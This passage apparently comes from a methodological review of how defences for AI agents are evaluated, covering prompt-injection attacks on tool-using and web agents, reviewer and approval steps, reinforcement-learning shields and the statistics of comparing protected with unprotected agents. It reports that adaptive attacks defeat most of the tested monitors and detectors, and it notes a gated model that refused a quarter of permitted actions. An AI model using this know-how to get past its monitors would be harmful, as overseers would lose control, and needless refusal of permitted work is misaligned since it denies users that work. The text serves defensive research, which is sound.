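In the five agent frameworks that Wang examined, a warning from the reviewer does not stop the agent by default. When Wang kept the same reviewer but made every warning end the run, the attack success rate fell from 48.3% to 10.8%. The change also ended 4 of 250 harmless runs.

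Wang explains the result with a formula:

attack success rate ≥ 1 − p_d · p_e

Here p_d is the chance that the review flags the attack, and p_e is the chance that the agent then stops. If p_e is zero, a better reviewer cannot help, by definition. But the formula predicts the size of the effect poorly. Wang estimates p_d at 0.71, so attacks should succeed about 100% of the time when warnings have no effect and at least 29% of the time when they always end the run. Both measured rates were far lower. Wang attributes the first gap to agents that stop or abandon the task on their own. The second gap may arise because each run includes several reviews but the formula counts only one.

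The experiment adds a measurement of how often a reviewer gives a warning that software can act on. With five commercial models, no more than 2% of attacks succeeded once warnings ended the run. But on tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, one of these models rarely gave its warnings in a form the software could read, and 47.3% of attacks on it still succeeded.

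### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

To deal with unclear warnings, Wang used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller, a small language model that reads the review and answers "halt" or "continue". The agents were ready-made models. The controller gains 10 points for a correct halt and 5 for correctly continuing, and loses 3 for an unnecessary halt and 10 for a missed one.

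| Controller | Attack success, clear reviews | Attack success, unclear reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Same language model, untrained | 1.87% | 2.63% |
| Trained language model | 1.84% | 0.71% |

Most of the improvement over keyword rules came from using a language model at all. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference on clear reviews and lowered the rate from 2.63% to 0.71% on unclear ones. With one type of unclear review, the trained controller also halted every harmless task. The reviews were synthetic, because the earlier experiments had not saved the original text, so how the controller would handle real ones is unknown.

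The controller in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* also learned by reinforcement learning, again with ready-made agents. It decides which of 17 tools an agent can see for each type of task, and its reward is

R = U − 0.3 · (1 − E) − 5 · B

where U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, E is the share of visible tools that the agent uses, and B counts the calls that the filter blocks. In production tests, the controller showed the agent a single tool, a memory search, whatever the task. The study blames a simulated training environment that made it too easy to score well on E. The system detects this failure and falls back on hand-written rules.

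On AgentDojo, the complete system reduced attack success only from 90.3% to 88.9%. These attacks work through the text the agent reads. Hiding unnecessary tools does little to stop them, because the agent can often do the damage with tools it needs for the real task.

### Results that follow from the set-up

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* also reports that its filter blocked all 70 attempts to run system commands and all 8 attempts to start another agent. A fixed rule forbids both types of call, so the filter would have blocked them regardless of who proposed them or what the learned controller chose. These results confirm that the filter worked as programmed, but they do not measure its performance against attacks that use permitted tools. The paper also counts 92 of 100 hostile tasks as neutralised, but the filter stopped only 38 of them, and the model refused the other 54.

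Qin and colleagues tested their checks in a simulation with no attacker and no reinforcement learning. The program injected violations at random, such as excessive force or a person coming too close, and the simulated monitor detected each one with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment. These probabilities averaged 0.60, and the measured detection rate was 0.613. Rival designs without a monitor scored zero.

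The lowest detection rate, 24.8% for people coming too close, also follows from the settings. This alarm works in only one of four equally likely environments, where its sensitivity is 0.9, so it should catch about 0.9 / 4 = 22.5% of such events. Measuring how well a monitor protects people would require tests with real sensors and real people moving around the robot.

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated 80 agents that decide whether to cooperate. A language model proposes messages to influence them. The governance rules reject messages that use fear or misleading claims and favour milder ones. They also reduce the effect of each message by 30% and make it fade faster. Neither the agents nor the language model learned by reinforcement learning in this study. Under the rules, cooperation fell from 0.873 to 0.770, while an autonomy score rose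 from 0.867 to 0.985. The score is

autonomy = 1 − 0.18 · average of (exposure × susceptibility)

where exposure is the accumulated effect of the messages on an agent. Since the rules directly reduce exposure, they are bound to raise this score. With the reported average exposure of 0.135 and an average susceptibility of 0.55, the formula gives about 0.987. Exposure also makes agents more likely to cooperate in the simulation, so the same reduction lowers cooperation. The study works out what its assumptions imply, but it doesn't measure anyone's autonomy. Its "adversarial" condition adds more rule-breaking messages for the filter to sort out, with no attacker who responds to the filter.

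### What the rules cost

A stricter check also blocks more legitimate work. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from outside sources to do their job. The agents were ready-made models with no further reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for one of these models, DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| Rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
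|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.086 |
| Developed on AgentDyn | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.007 |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.000 |

The agent in the last row has a perfect security score but could hardly do anything. Two rival defences in the same comparison also had an attack success rate of zero, and they completed no tasks. How much ActGov's rules reduced task completion depended on the model. For three other models, the rules from AgentDyn lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by at most about 0.03.

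Whether the rules are worth having depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Let q be the share of tasks that someone attacks, and let H be the harm of a successful attack, measured in completed tasks. From the first two rows, the rules are worthwhile if

0.079 · q · H > 0.167 · (1 − q) + 0.218 · q

The rules are worthwhile if the harm they prevent outweighs the work lost because of them. If one task in ten is under attack, that requires a successful attack to be as bad as losing about 22 completed tasks. If one in a hundred is, the figure is about 212. A leaked patient list probably exceeds both thresholds, while a wrong entry in a shared calendar probably doesn't. With the rules from the other benchmark, the thresholds rise to about 77 and 775.

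These calculations use ActGov's results against fixed attacks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues developed the rules on half of the benchmark's attack cases, with human review, and tested them on the other half, so the rules had been tuned to cases similar to the test cases. A low attack success rate after adding a defence also means little without the rate before it, which was already low in this study. Without a defence, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.1% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-pro, compared with 90.3% against a different model in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*.

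### Fixed and adaptive attacks on web agents

The earlier study of twelve language-model defences found that adaptive attacks broke most of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) similarly compared defences for agents that operate websites. It used a ready-made model, again with no further reinforcement learning, in two kinds of agent. The screenshot agent sees only an image of the page, while the browser agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields.

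The attacker controls a pop-up on the page. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, enters text on a fake login page or grants a permission before the defence intervenes. For each defence and kind of agent, the researchers ran 540 tests with fixed pages and 540 with pages adapted to the defence. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and has up to ten attempts to improve each page. The table shows attack success with fixed pages, then with adapted ones.

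| Defence | Browser agent | Screenshot agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed pages only) | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious screenshots | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the instructions | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
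| A written warning from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench | 89.4% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 99.1% |

SnapGuard looked by far the best against fixed pages but lost most of its advantage against adapted ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, averaged over all the defences tested.

Part of the increase may have nothing to do with the defences, because the adapted pages were probably also better at persuading the agent. One detector not in the table never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, so it gave the browser agent no protection, yet attack success still rose from 89.3% to 95.6% with adapted pages. That rise of 6.3 percentage points is too small to explain SnapGuard's collapse.

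Adaptive attacks barely changed DeAction's result for the browser agent, but DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Retraining cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero, but it raised the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent from 1.1% to 76.7%.

Wang's experiments had similar results. The best of four checks on the agent's plan limited the success rate of fixed attacks to 1.1%. When the attacker could try eight versions, the check missed 56% to 60% of attacks, depending on the type. Some missed attacks did no harm, and the final success rate ranged from 2.5% for the most resistant model to 31.2% for the least resistant.

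None of the web defences is a fixed permission list, so these results don't show that ActGov would fail as badly. If a rule forbids a whole type of call and every call passes through the check, rewording the attack can't get that call approved. Rules that depend on how a language model interprets the context are more vulnerable. ActGov uses both kinds of rule, and an adaptive test would have to examine them separately.

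### Human approval

Human approval is the least tested step in the sequence. Qin and colleagues' system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the approval step all of these requests went through. But the program drew the approvals at random, with no people involved. The test therefore shows that the software waits for approval, but not whether human approvers would reject harmful requests.

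For a system with an approval step, the attack success rate is roughly

share of attacks that reach the approver × share of those that the approver accepts

plus any attacks that never trigger the step. None of the studies described here measured the second factor with real people. ActGov's rules can also call for a user's approval, but its evaluation reports only task completion and attack success.

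False information can mislead an approver too. If the pharmacist sees only the assistant's explanation of why it needs to send a file, the attacker's email may have shaped that explanation. Showing the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the tool call, avoids this problem, but it helps only if the pharmacist knows which recipient is correct.

The number of requests could matter as much as their wording. If every DeAction alarm went to a person, about 72% of harmless browser tasks would interrupt someone. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, the approver would face more than 700 false alarms for each attack, and might well start approving requests without reading them. To test this, an experiment could give pharmacists a realistic mix of harmless and harmful requests at different rates and count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. To measure protection against an adaptive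 attacker, it would also need to let the attacker revise the requests after seeing which ones the pharmacists accept.

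## How protected and unprotected agents are compared

To find out whether a shield, a constraint or an approval step helps against an attacker, a researcher has to compare agents that have it with agents that don't. Both groups have to run with and without the attack, which gives four conditions.

### The four-cell design

Suppose a hospital tests delivery robots with and without a governance measure, and counts the runs in which a robot enters the operating theatre corridor, which is off limits. The figures in this example are invented.

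| Robots | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 20% | 60% |
| Protected | 2% | 30% |

Leaving out any one cell makes some question unanswerable. If the hospital never attacked the protected robots, it would know only that the measure works when there is no attack. In a typical result of this kind, from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a safety filter allowed no violations during training on two tasks, across five random seeds (separately initialised training runs), but there was no attacker.

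If the hospital never attacked the unprotected robots, it couldn't tell whether 30% was a success or a failure. The studies of constrained robots described earlier had this problem because they had no unconstrained group. The hospital also needs to know how both groups behave when nobody attacks. Otherwise, 30% might be the protected robots' normal violation rate, and the hospital couldn't tell how many of the unprotected robots' violations the attack caused.

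### Points, multiples and odds

Whether the measure made the robots less sensitive to attack depends on the scale.

| Effect of the attack | Unprotected | Protected | Less affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in violations, in percentage points | 40 | 28 | Protected |
| Violations multiplied by | 3 | 15 | Unprotected |
| Odds of a violation multiplied by | 6 | 21 | Unprotected |
| Share of safe runs that stay safe | 50% | 71% | Protected |

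All four rows are correct. The protected robots break the rule so rarely in normal runs that even a small rise is a large multiple of their normal rate. Counting safe runs instead of violations reverses the ranking again, although both rows compare ratios from the same data. An agent that breaks the rule in 80% of normal runs can get worse by at most 20 percentage points, however easy it is to fool.

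The rate under attack is easier to interpret, because the measure halves it from 60% to 30%. Without an attack, the measure prevents 90% of violations, so it is relatively less effective under attack. In absolute terms it prevents more, 30 violations per 100 runs instead of 18. If someone attacks a share q of all runs, it prevents

18 + 12q

violations per 100 runs. A hospital deciding whether to buy the measure probably needs this figure, since a robot in the theatre corridor does the same harm whatever sent it there. A researcher who wants to know whether the policy has become harder to mislead should look at the actions it proposes. In either case the choice of scale should come before the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that favours the measure.

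### Training with the measure and testing without it

A shield can be present while the agent learns, while it works, or both. If the protected group has the shield in both phases and the unprotected group has it in neither, the comparison can't separate what the agent learned from what the shield blocked. Having the shield on or off in each phase gives four kinds of agent.

Two studies have compared protected and unprotected agents. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight without leaving a permitted zone slightly smaller than the figure. The highest possible return was 250. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake, with a shield that checks 15 steps ahead for collisions.

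| Agent | Tested without the measure | Tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone trained without a filter (return) | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| Drone trained with a filter (return) | 31.2 | 214.1 |
| Snake player trained without a shield (wins in 1,000 games) | 870 | 913 |
| Snake player trained with a shield (wins in 1,000 games) | 698 | 906 |

In the crossed design, adding the filter to a drone that had trained without it lowered its return by 22 points, and training with the filter recovered 14 of them. The remaining loss of about 8 points is the difference between the drone that never had a filter (222.1) and the one that always had it (214.1), so comparing only those two would not show the two larger effects. The drone trained with the filter also came to depend on it, and its return collapsed when the filter was removed.

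Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed most of this dependence by penalising the drone more heavily whenever the filter corrected it. With a penalty ten times as large, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter. But all the drones still broke the position or speed limits when they flew without the filter, and none did with it. An evaluator who looked only at the return would have concluded that the filter was no longer needed.

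Neither study attacked its agents. Running each of the four kinds with and without an attack gives eight cells, as in this extension of the hospital example:

| Shield in training | Shield in use | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 35% | 75% |
| No | Yes | 3% | 32% |
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 30% |

In these invented figures, nearly all the benefit comes from blocking, and training with the shield has made the policy itself worse. If an attacker switched the shield off, the robot's violation rate would be 75%, compared with 60% for a robot that never had a shield. In the shield-removal experiment described earlier, phasing out the shield avoided much of this harm when nobody attacked.

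### Unequal training, attacks and selection

Protected and unprotected agents should differ only in the measure being tested, which is hard to arrange. In the drone study, a training step took 11.6 milliseconds with the filter and 2.3 without it, so giving both groups the same number of steps gives the protected group about five times as much computing time. In Snake, shielded games last longer early in training because the player collides less, so an equal number of games would give the shielded player more steps to learn from. The researchers therefore counted steps instead of games. No training budget is neutral in every respect, so it is safest to report results for more than one.

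Tuning can matter as much as training time. The filter-trained drone's return was about 7% higher than an ordinary drone's when both flew with the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several penalties for constraint violations on the ordinary drone, the advantage over the best version shrank to about 2%. Researchers should therefore try the same number of settings for protected and unprotected agents.

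The choice of attack can also favour one group. An attack tuned only on unprotected agents makes the measure look too good, as the static attacks described earlier do. Spending weeks tuning an attack against the protected agents while using a standard one on the others makes the measure look useless or harmful. The comparison is fairer if evaluators tune a separate attack for each group with the same budget, run both attacks on both groups, and compare each group's worse result.

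Researchers can also create a false difference between the groups by choosing agents after testing them. If ten agents come from the same training method and their results follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, comparing the best of ten protected agents with the average unprotected agent makes the measure look, on average, 15 points better than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that reporting only the top few runs was not uncommon at the time. Researchers can avoid the problem by using separate test cases to choose agents, applying the same selection rule to both groups, and publishing the results of the agents they did not choose.

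### Unequal skill

Differences in skill are harder to remove. A weak agent has little return to lose, and its actions may also depend less on what it observes, so an attack on its observations may have less effect on what it does.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) tested agents that directed one of two armies in military scenarios built in the game StarCraft II. The attacker altered the map image and unit data with the one-step gradient method. Most fully trained agents lost much of their reward even at small values of ε. One agent, trained with the A3C algorithm, held up well but earned much less than its PPO counterpart when there was no attack.

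To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of skill, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent for 1 million time steps instead of about 40 million, until it earned about as much as the A3C agent. The attack also had little effect on this partly trained agent. The researchers then made 10,000 random changes to one observation and found that both weak agents' networks usually gave almost the same output, which explains why small changes seldom altered the agents' actions. The evidence comes from one partly trained agent on one map, but it fits the coin-tossing policy described earlier, which no false observation could harm.

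Constraints often lower an agent's performance, so protected agents could look robust only because they have less performance to lose under attack. One remedy is to save copies of the agents throughout training and compare protected and unprotected copies that earn the same return when not under attack. But if the protective measure causes the lower performance, this matching removes part of the measure's real effect. It can also select an unprotected copy from early in training, which nobody would deploy. It therefore makes sense to report results for both the finished agents, to help readers choose between them, and the matched copies, to help explain why they differ.

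*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar test of robots that keep learning after deployment. The test would compare the same robot with and without governance over its working life, at equal competence. As of July 2026, Qin, Luan and colleagues knew of no such test.

### Control conditions

A measure also affects agents in ways unrelated to its content. For example, an agent that receives refusals might become more cautious regardless of what the refusals are about. A control condition keeps these side effects but omits the part being tested, like a placebo in a drug trial.

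*Governed Individuation* tested three small ready-made language models with several controls, but with no attacker and no further reinforcement learning. The models chose actions for a robot, and a gate refused the forbidden ones. A model then summed up the refusals as a general principle, which it could consult in new situations with forbidden actions it had not seen. In one control, the researchers shuffled the reasons for the refusals so they no longer matched the actions. In another, the principle came from an unrelated set of rules. The table shows how often each model proposed a forbidden action.

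| Information given to the model | Mistral | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 43% | 55% |
| Principle from its own refusals | 0% | 26% | 43% |
| Shuffled refusals | 0% | 22% | 28% |
| Principle from unrelated rules | 14% | 29% | 43% |

The shuffled refusals worked at least as well as the principle in all three models, so matching each action to the right reason added nothing. The first two rows alone therefore do not show that the models had learned the operator's rule. Qin and colleagues call the effect "diffuse caution", and a follow-up test supports this reading. With the principle, Mistral also refused 26% of permitted actions that merely resembled forbidden ones, compared with none when it had only a general instruction to be careful. The result did not hold in a version with software tasks, where the principle lowered Mistral's rate from 14% to zero and the shuffled refusals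 left it unchanged.

In another control, the model received a notice that it had been refused, but the notice didn't name the refused action. On 14 tasks, Qwen proposed forbidden actions 35.7% of the time with no feedback, 22.9% with this notice and 5.4% when the notice named the action. About two fifths of the improvement therefore came from telling the model that it had been refused. With Mistral, the gap between the two kinds of notice was smaller (11.6% against 6.2%) and could easily be due to chance.

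The same researchers gave two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the choice between permitted and forbidden actions. Neither model proposed anything forbidden or turned down anything permitted, with or without a rule, so a comparison on this benchmark can't show any benefit from a rule for such models.

The study's separate count of forbidden proposals, described earlier, also helps keep readers from concluding that the gate taught the models not to propose forbidden changes. In the programming tasks, Mistral and Qwen proposed such changes in 27% and 31% of runs, respectively, and each model did so in all 12 runs of its hardest task. The gate blocked all of these changes.

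### What counts as one observation

Suppose a robot study trains five agents per group and tests each in 100 episodes. It has 500 episodes per group but only five independent results about the training method, because all the episodes of one agent depend on the same trained network. The variance of a group's average is

σ_b² / k + σ_w² / (k · m)

where k is the number of agents, m the number of episodes for each, σ_b² the variance between agents and σ_w² the variance between episodes of the same agent. If the average violation rate is 30% and the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 4.9 points. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give 2.0 points and make the result look far more certain than it is. Running 10,000 episodes per agent would lower the true standard error only to 4.5 points, so the study needs more agents rather than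 more episodes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* illustrated how much training runs can vary. The researchers trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds were different. A single split of ten runs can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to distrust a small difference between two groups of five.

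The right unit of analysis depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether a measure works on new tasks should treat each task as one observation. *Governed Individuation* reports two p-values for Mistral's fall from 34% to zero. Treating each of the seven unseen tasks as one observation gives p = 0.25, so the fall could well be due to chance. The p-value drops to 0.0006 when all 35 combinations of task and seed are counted separately, but repeating a task with another seed adds little independent evidence about other tasks.

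The study tested its own gate against 32 disguised actions. The strongest version of the gate let none through, while a version that checked only names let through 75%. The 32 actions were eight disguises for each of four types of forbidden effect, and the results were the same for all four types, so they are closer to eight independent tests than to 32.

### Paired seeds

Some of the variation between runs comes from things both groups can share, such as the map, the starting position and the network's initial weights. Researchers can use the same seed for one protected and one unprotected agent and analyse the difference within each pair. The variance of the average difference is then

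(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where n is the number of pairs, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations in the two groups, and ρ is the correlation between the results within a pair. If the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.9 makes each run worth ten unpaired ones, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it worth two.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared paired and independent analyses of a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy by reinforcement learning, with or without the option of a universal basic income. Both versions used the same 22 seeds, giving 44 runs. Under one of the training objectives, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change excluded zero when the analysis paired runs by seed (−0.052 to −0.027), but included zero when it treated the same runs as independent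 (−0.097 to 0.018).

Correlations in that simulation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. They may be much lower for two robots that start with the same weights but soon act differently and so learn from different experiences. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than not pairing. Sharma argues that nothing is lost if the correlation is zero. This is true of the variance, but with only five pairs the usual t-interval would be about 20% wider than for two independent groups of five, because the paired analysis estimates the variation from five differences rather than ten separate results.

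### How many agents a comparison needs

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of independent trials that each group needs to tell two rates apart. It comes from clinical research but applies to any yes-or-no outcome:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

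| Comparison | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 60% against 30% | 42 per group |
| 20% against 2% | 47 per group |
| 30% against 20% | about 290 per group |
| 30% against 25% | about 1,250 per group |
| A rise of 40 points against a rise of 28 points | about 340 in each of four cells |

The last row applies the same reasoning to the hospital example. It takes 42 trials per group to show that the measure halves violations under attack, but about eight times as many in each cell to show that it reduces the rise in violations caused by the attack. A study large enough to support the first claim can therefore be much too small to support the second.

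Studies of reinforcement learning often train five agents, one per seed. Five agents can provide more information than five yes-or-no trials because each agent's violation rate can come from many episodes. But if these rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each group, five agents per group give 80% power only for a difference of about 20 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points at the same power takes about 17 agents per group. These calculations use the t-distribution, which *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* recommends for groups smaller than about 30.

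Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to do such calculations for reinforcement learning. Their later guide, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares statistical tests, including on results that don't follow a bell curve.

A result of zero violations also needs a confidence interval. If none of five trained agents breaks a rule, up to 45% of all agents trained the same way might still do so, at 95% confidence. The main evidence for the safety filter that had no violations in five seeds is the proof that it works. The five runs mostly confirm that the software matches the proof.

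### Reading a published comparison

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, May 2026) compares ordinary and defended policies. Four simulated robots share one policy and have to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking each other. The defence is robustness training, not a governance measure, but readers can check the comparison in the same way. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The last two columns show results under a ten-step PGD attack with five random starts, counting only the worst.

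| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst of 21 settings | PGD, ε = 0.20 | PGD, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adversarial | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

The results cover both policies with and without an attack. The policies do almost equally well without one, so unequal skill can't explain the differences under attack. It also doesn't matter much whether the comparison uses points lost or the share of normal success kept. In the worst setting, the ordinary policy loses 93 points and keeps 3% of its normal success, while the policy with smoothing loses 17.5 points and keeps 82%.

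The advantage depends heavily on the attack. It is 75 points in the worst setting but only 10 under the repeated PGD attack at ε = 0.20. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% figure to a one-step attack at the same ε. One-step attacks are normally weaker than PGD, so PGD evidently failed to find the most harmful changes here. A better attack might also do more damage to the defended policies. The average over 21 settings is less informative about attackers than it seems, because 11 of the settings are random noise or missing data.

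The attacker used each policy's own network to compute the attack, which is fair to both. Training was less equal, because the adversarially trained policy started from the finished ordinary policy and so had more training in total. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps would have been a useful control. Ahmed also chose the adversarially trained copy by its success under attack, on maps that were not part of the final test. Ahmed apparently did not select the ordinary policy this way, which may explain some of the gap, since he found that choosing by normal success tended to pick more fragile copies.

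The largest uncertainty comes from the small number of agents. The ordinary and adversarial policies had one training run each. The policy with smoothing had three, but all started from the same adversarially trained copy. Their results in the worst setting were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 92%, and this covers only the variation from the last stage of training. Ahmed also reports that smoothing raised average success by 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval comes from resampling the 21 settings, so it measures how much the gain varies between settings for these particular policies and doesn't include variation from retraining them.

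The study is therefore good evidence that these two defended policies withstand the tested one-step attack far better than this ordinary policy does. How much the method would help in a new training run is much less certain.

### A short protocol

The following steps would avoid most of these problems.

1. Before any testing, write down the threat model, the main outcome, the scale and the smallest difference that would matter, and calculate how many agents are needed to detect it.
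2. Train both groups with the same seeds, the same budget and the same number of attempts at tuning. If the measure can be switched on and off, also train agents with it and test them without it, and the reverse.
3. Add a control that imitates the measure without its content, such as random refusals at the same rate.
4. Choose which agents to test by the same rule in both groups, using cases that are not part of the final test.
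5. Tune an attack against each group with the same budget, and run every attack on both groups.
6. Test all agents on the same episodes, with and without the attack. Record the return, the violations, and the actions that the policy proposed as well as those that went through.
7. Reduce each agent's episodes to one figure per condition, and calculate intervals from the differences between agents or pairs of agents.
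8. Publish every cell and every agent, including the agents that did badly.

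## What such comparisons can and cannot show

A comparison that follows this protocol still tests only particular agents against particular attacks. Developers, buyers and regulators usually have broader questions, such as whether a measure works in general or a system is safe to use.

### From a test result to a safe system

In the earlier hospital example, robots under attack entered the theatre corridor in 60% of runs without the measure and 30% with it. People might draw four conclusions from this, each stronger than the last.

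| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The protected robots did better under these attacks | Results for both groups under the same attacks, from enough robots to rule out chance |
| The measure caused the difference | Groups that differ only in the measure |
| No attack within the threat model raises the protected robots' rate above 30% | A proof, or a search of every permitted attack |
| The deployed robots are safe | Evidence that the threat model covers real attackers, that the test resembles the hospital, and that the remaining harm is acceptable |

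A difference between two groups may have causes other than the measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains one comparison with this problem and one that largely avoids it. Claude Code is a coding agent built on a language model. In manual mode it asks the user to approve its actions, while in auto mode a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

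Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. But the researchers did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. For example, each mode could have had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous.

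The better comparison is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal approval request. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both judged the same commands, so differences between commands can't explain the result. The experiment also gives a figure for human approval, which the studies of permission checks lacked. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their own work was not at risk, though, so they may have been less careful than they would be in their jobs.

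A measure that clearly causes an improvement on average may leave the worst case unchanged. Suppose the hospital tested its robots with two printed patterns, each of which sent an unprotected robot into the corridor in 60% of runs. If the measure stops one pattern completely and has no effect on the other, the average success rate of the attacks falls to 30%. An attacker who knows this will use the second pattern and still succeed 60% of the time. Inferring the worst case from such a test requires assuming that it included the most damaging attack and reported that attack's results separately. A certificate requires neither this assumption nor an unprotected group for comparison.

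Concluding that the robot is safe in use requires further assumptions. The real attacker must be no more capable than the one in the threat model, the hospital must run the same software that the researchers tested, and the recorded violations must include the harms that matter. Even if the robot enters an operating area in at most 30% of runs, it is still unsafe. Software and attacks also change after a test. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

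### Why one success outweighs many failures

One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that no permitted attack works. Nasr and colleagues apply this rule to language-model defences and conclude that a defence is not robust if it fails against any of their adaptive methods. Two of the twelve defences they tested make the user's task more prominent in the text the model reads. Fixed attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The participants in a competition, who numbered over 500, found 265 successful attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

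The success must be genuine, so Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks did not merely exploit the scoring. It must also fall within the threat model. Even then, one success doesn't refute the weaker claim that attacks rarely work. After one success in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1.6%, so a developer who claimed a rate below 5% could still be right.

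Failed attacks never prove that no attack works. They only limit the success rate of attacks like those in the test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%. For n trials without a success, it is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

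This limit applies to attacks drawn from the same mix as those in the test. Suppose an attacker can send any of 1,000 messages, three of which always work while the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 different messages at random has a 34% chance of missing all three. The average success rate over the 1,000 messages is 0.3%, but an attacker who finds one of the three will succeed every time.

A low success rate may also give little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

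### A test with no successful attacks

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode. The test used 72 scenarios in which the agent came across hostile instructions while working, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud. In the reported results, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

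How low a limit this puts on the true rate depends on what counts as an independent trial.

| Assumption | Independent trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is independent | 720 | 0.42% |
| Runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 | about 131 | about 2.3% |
| Repeating a scenario adds nothing | 72 | 4.1% |

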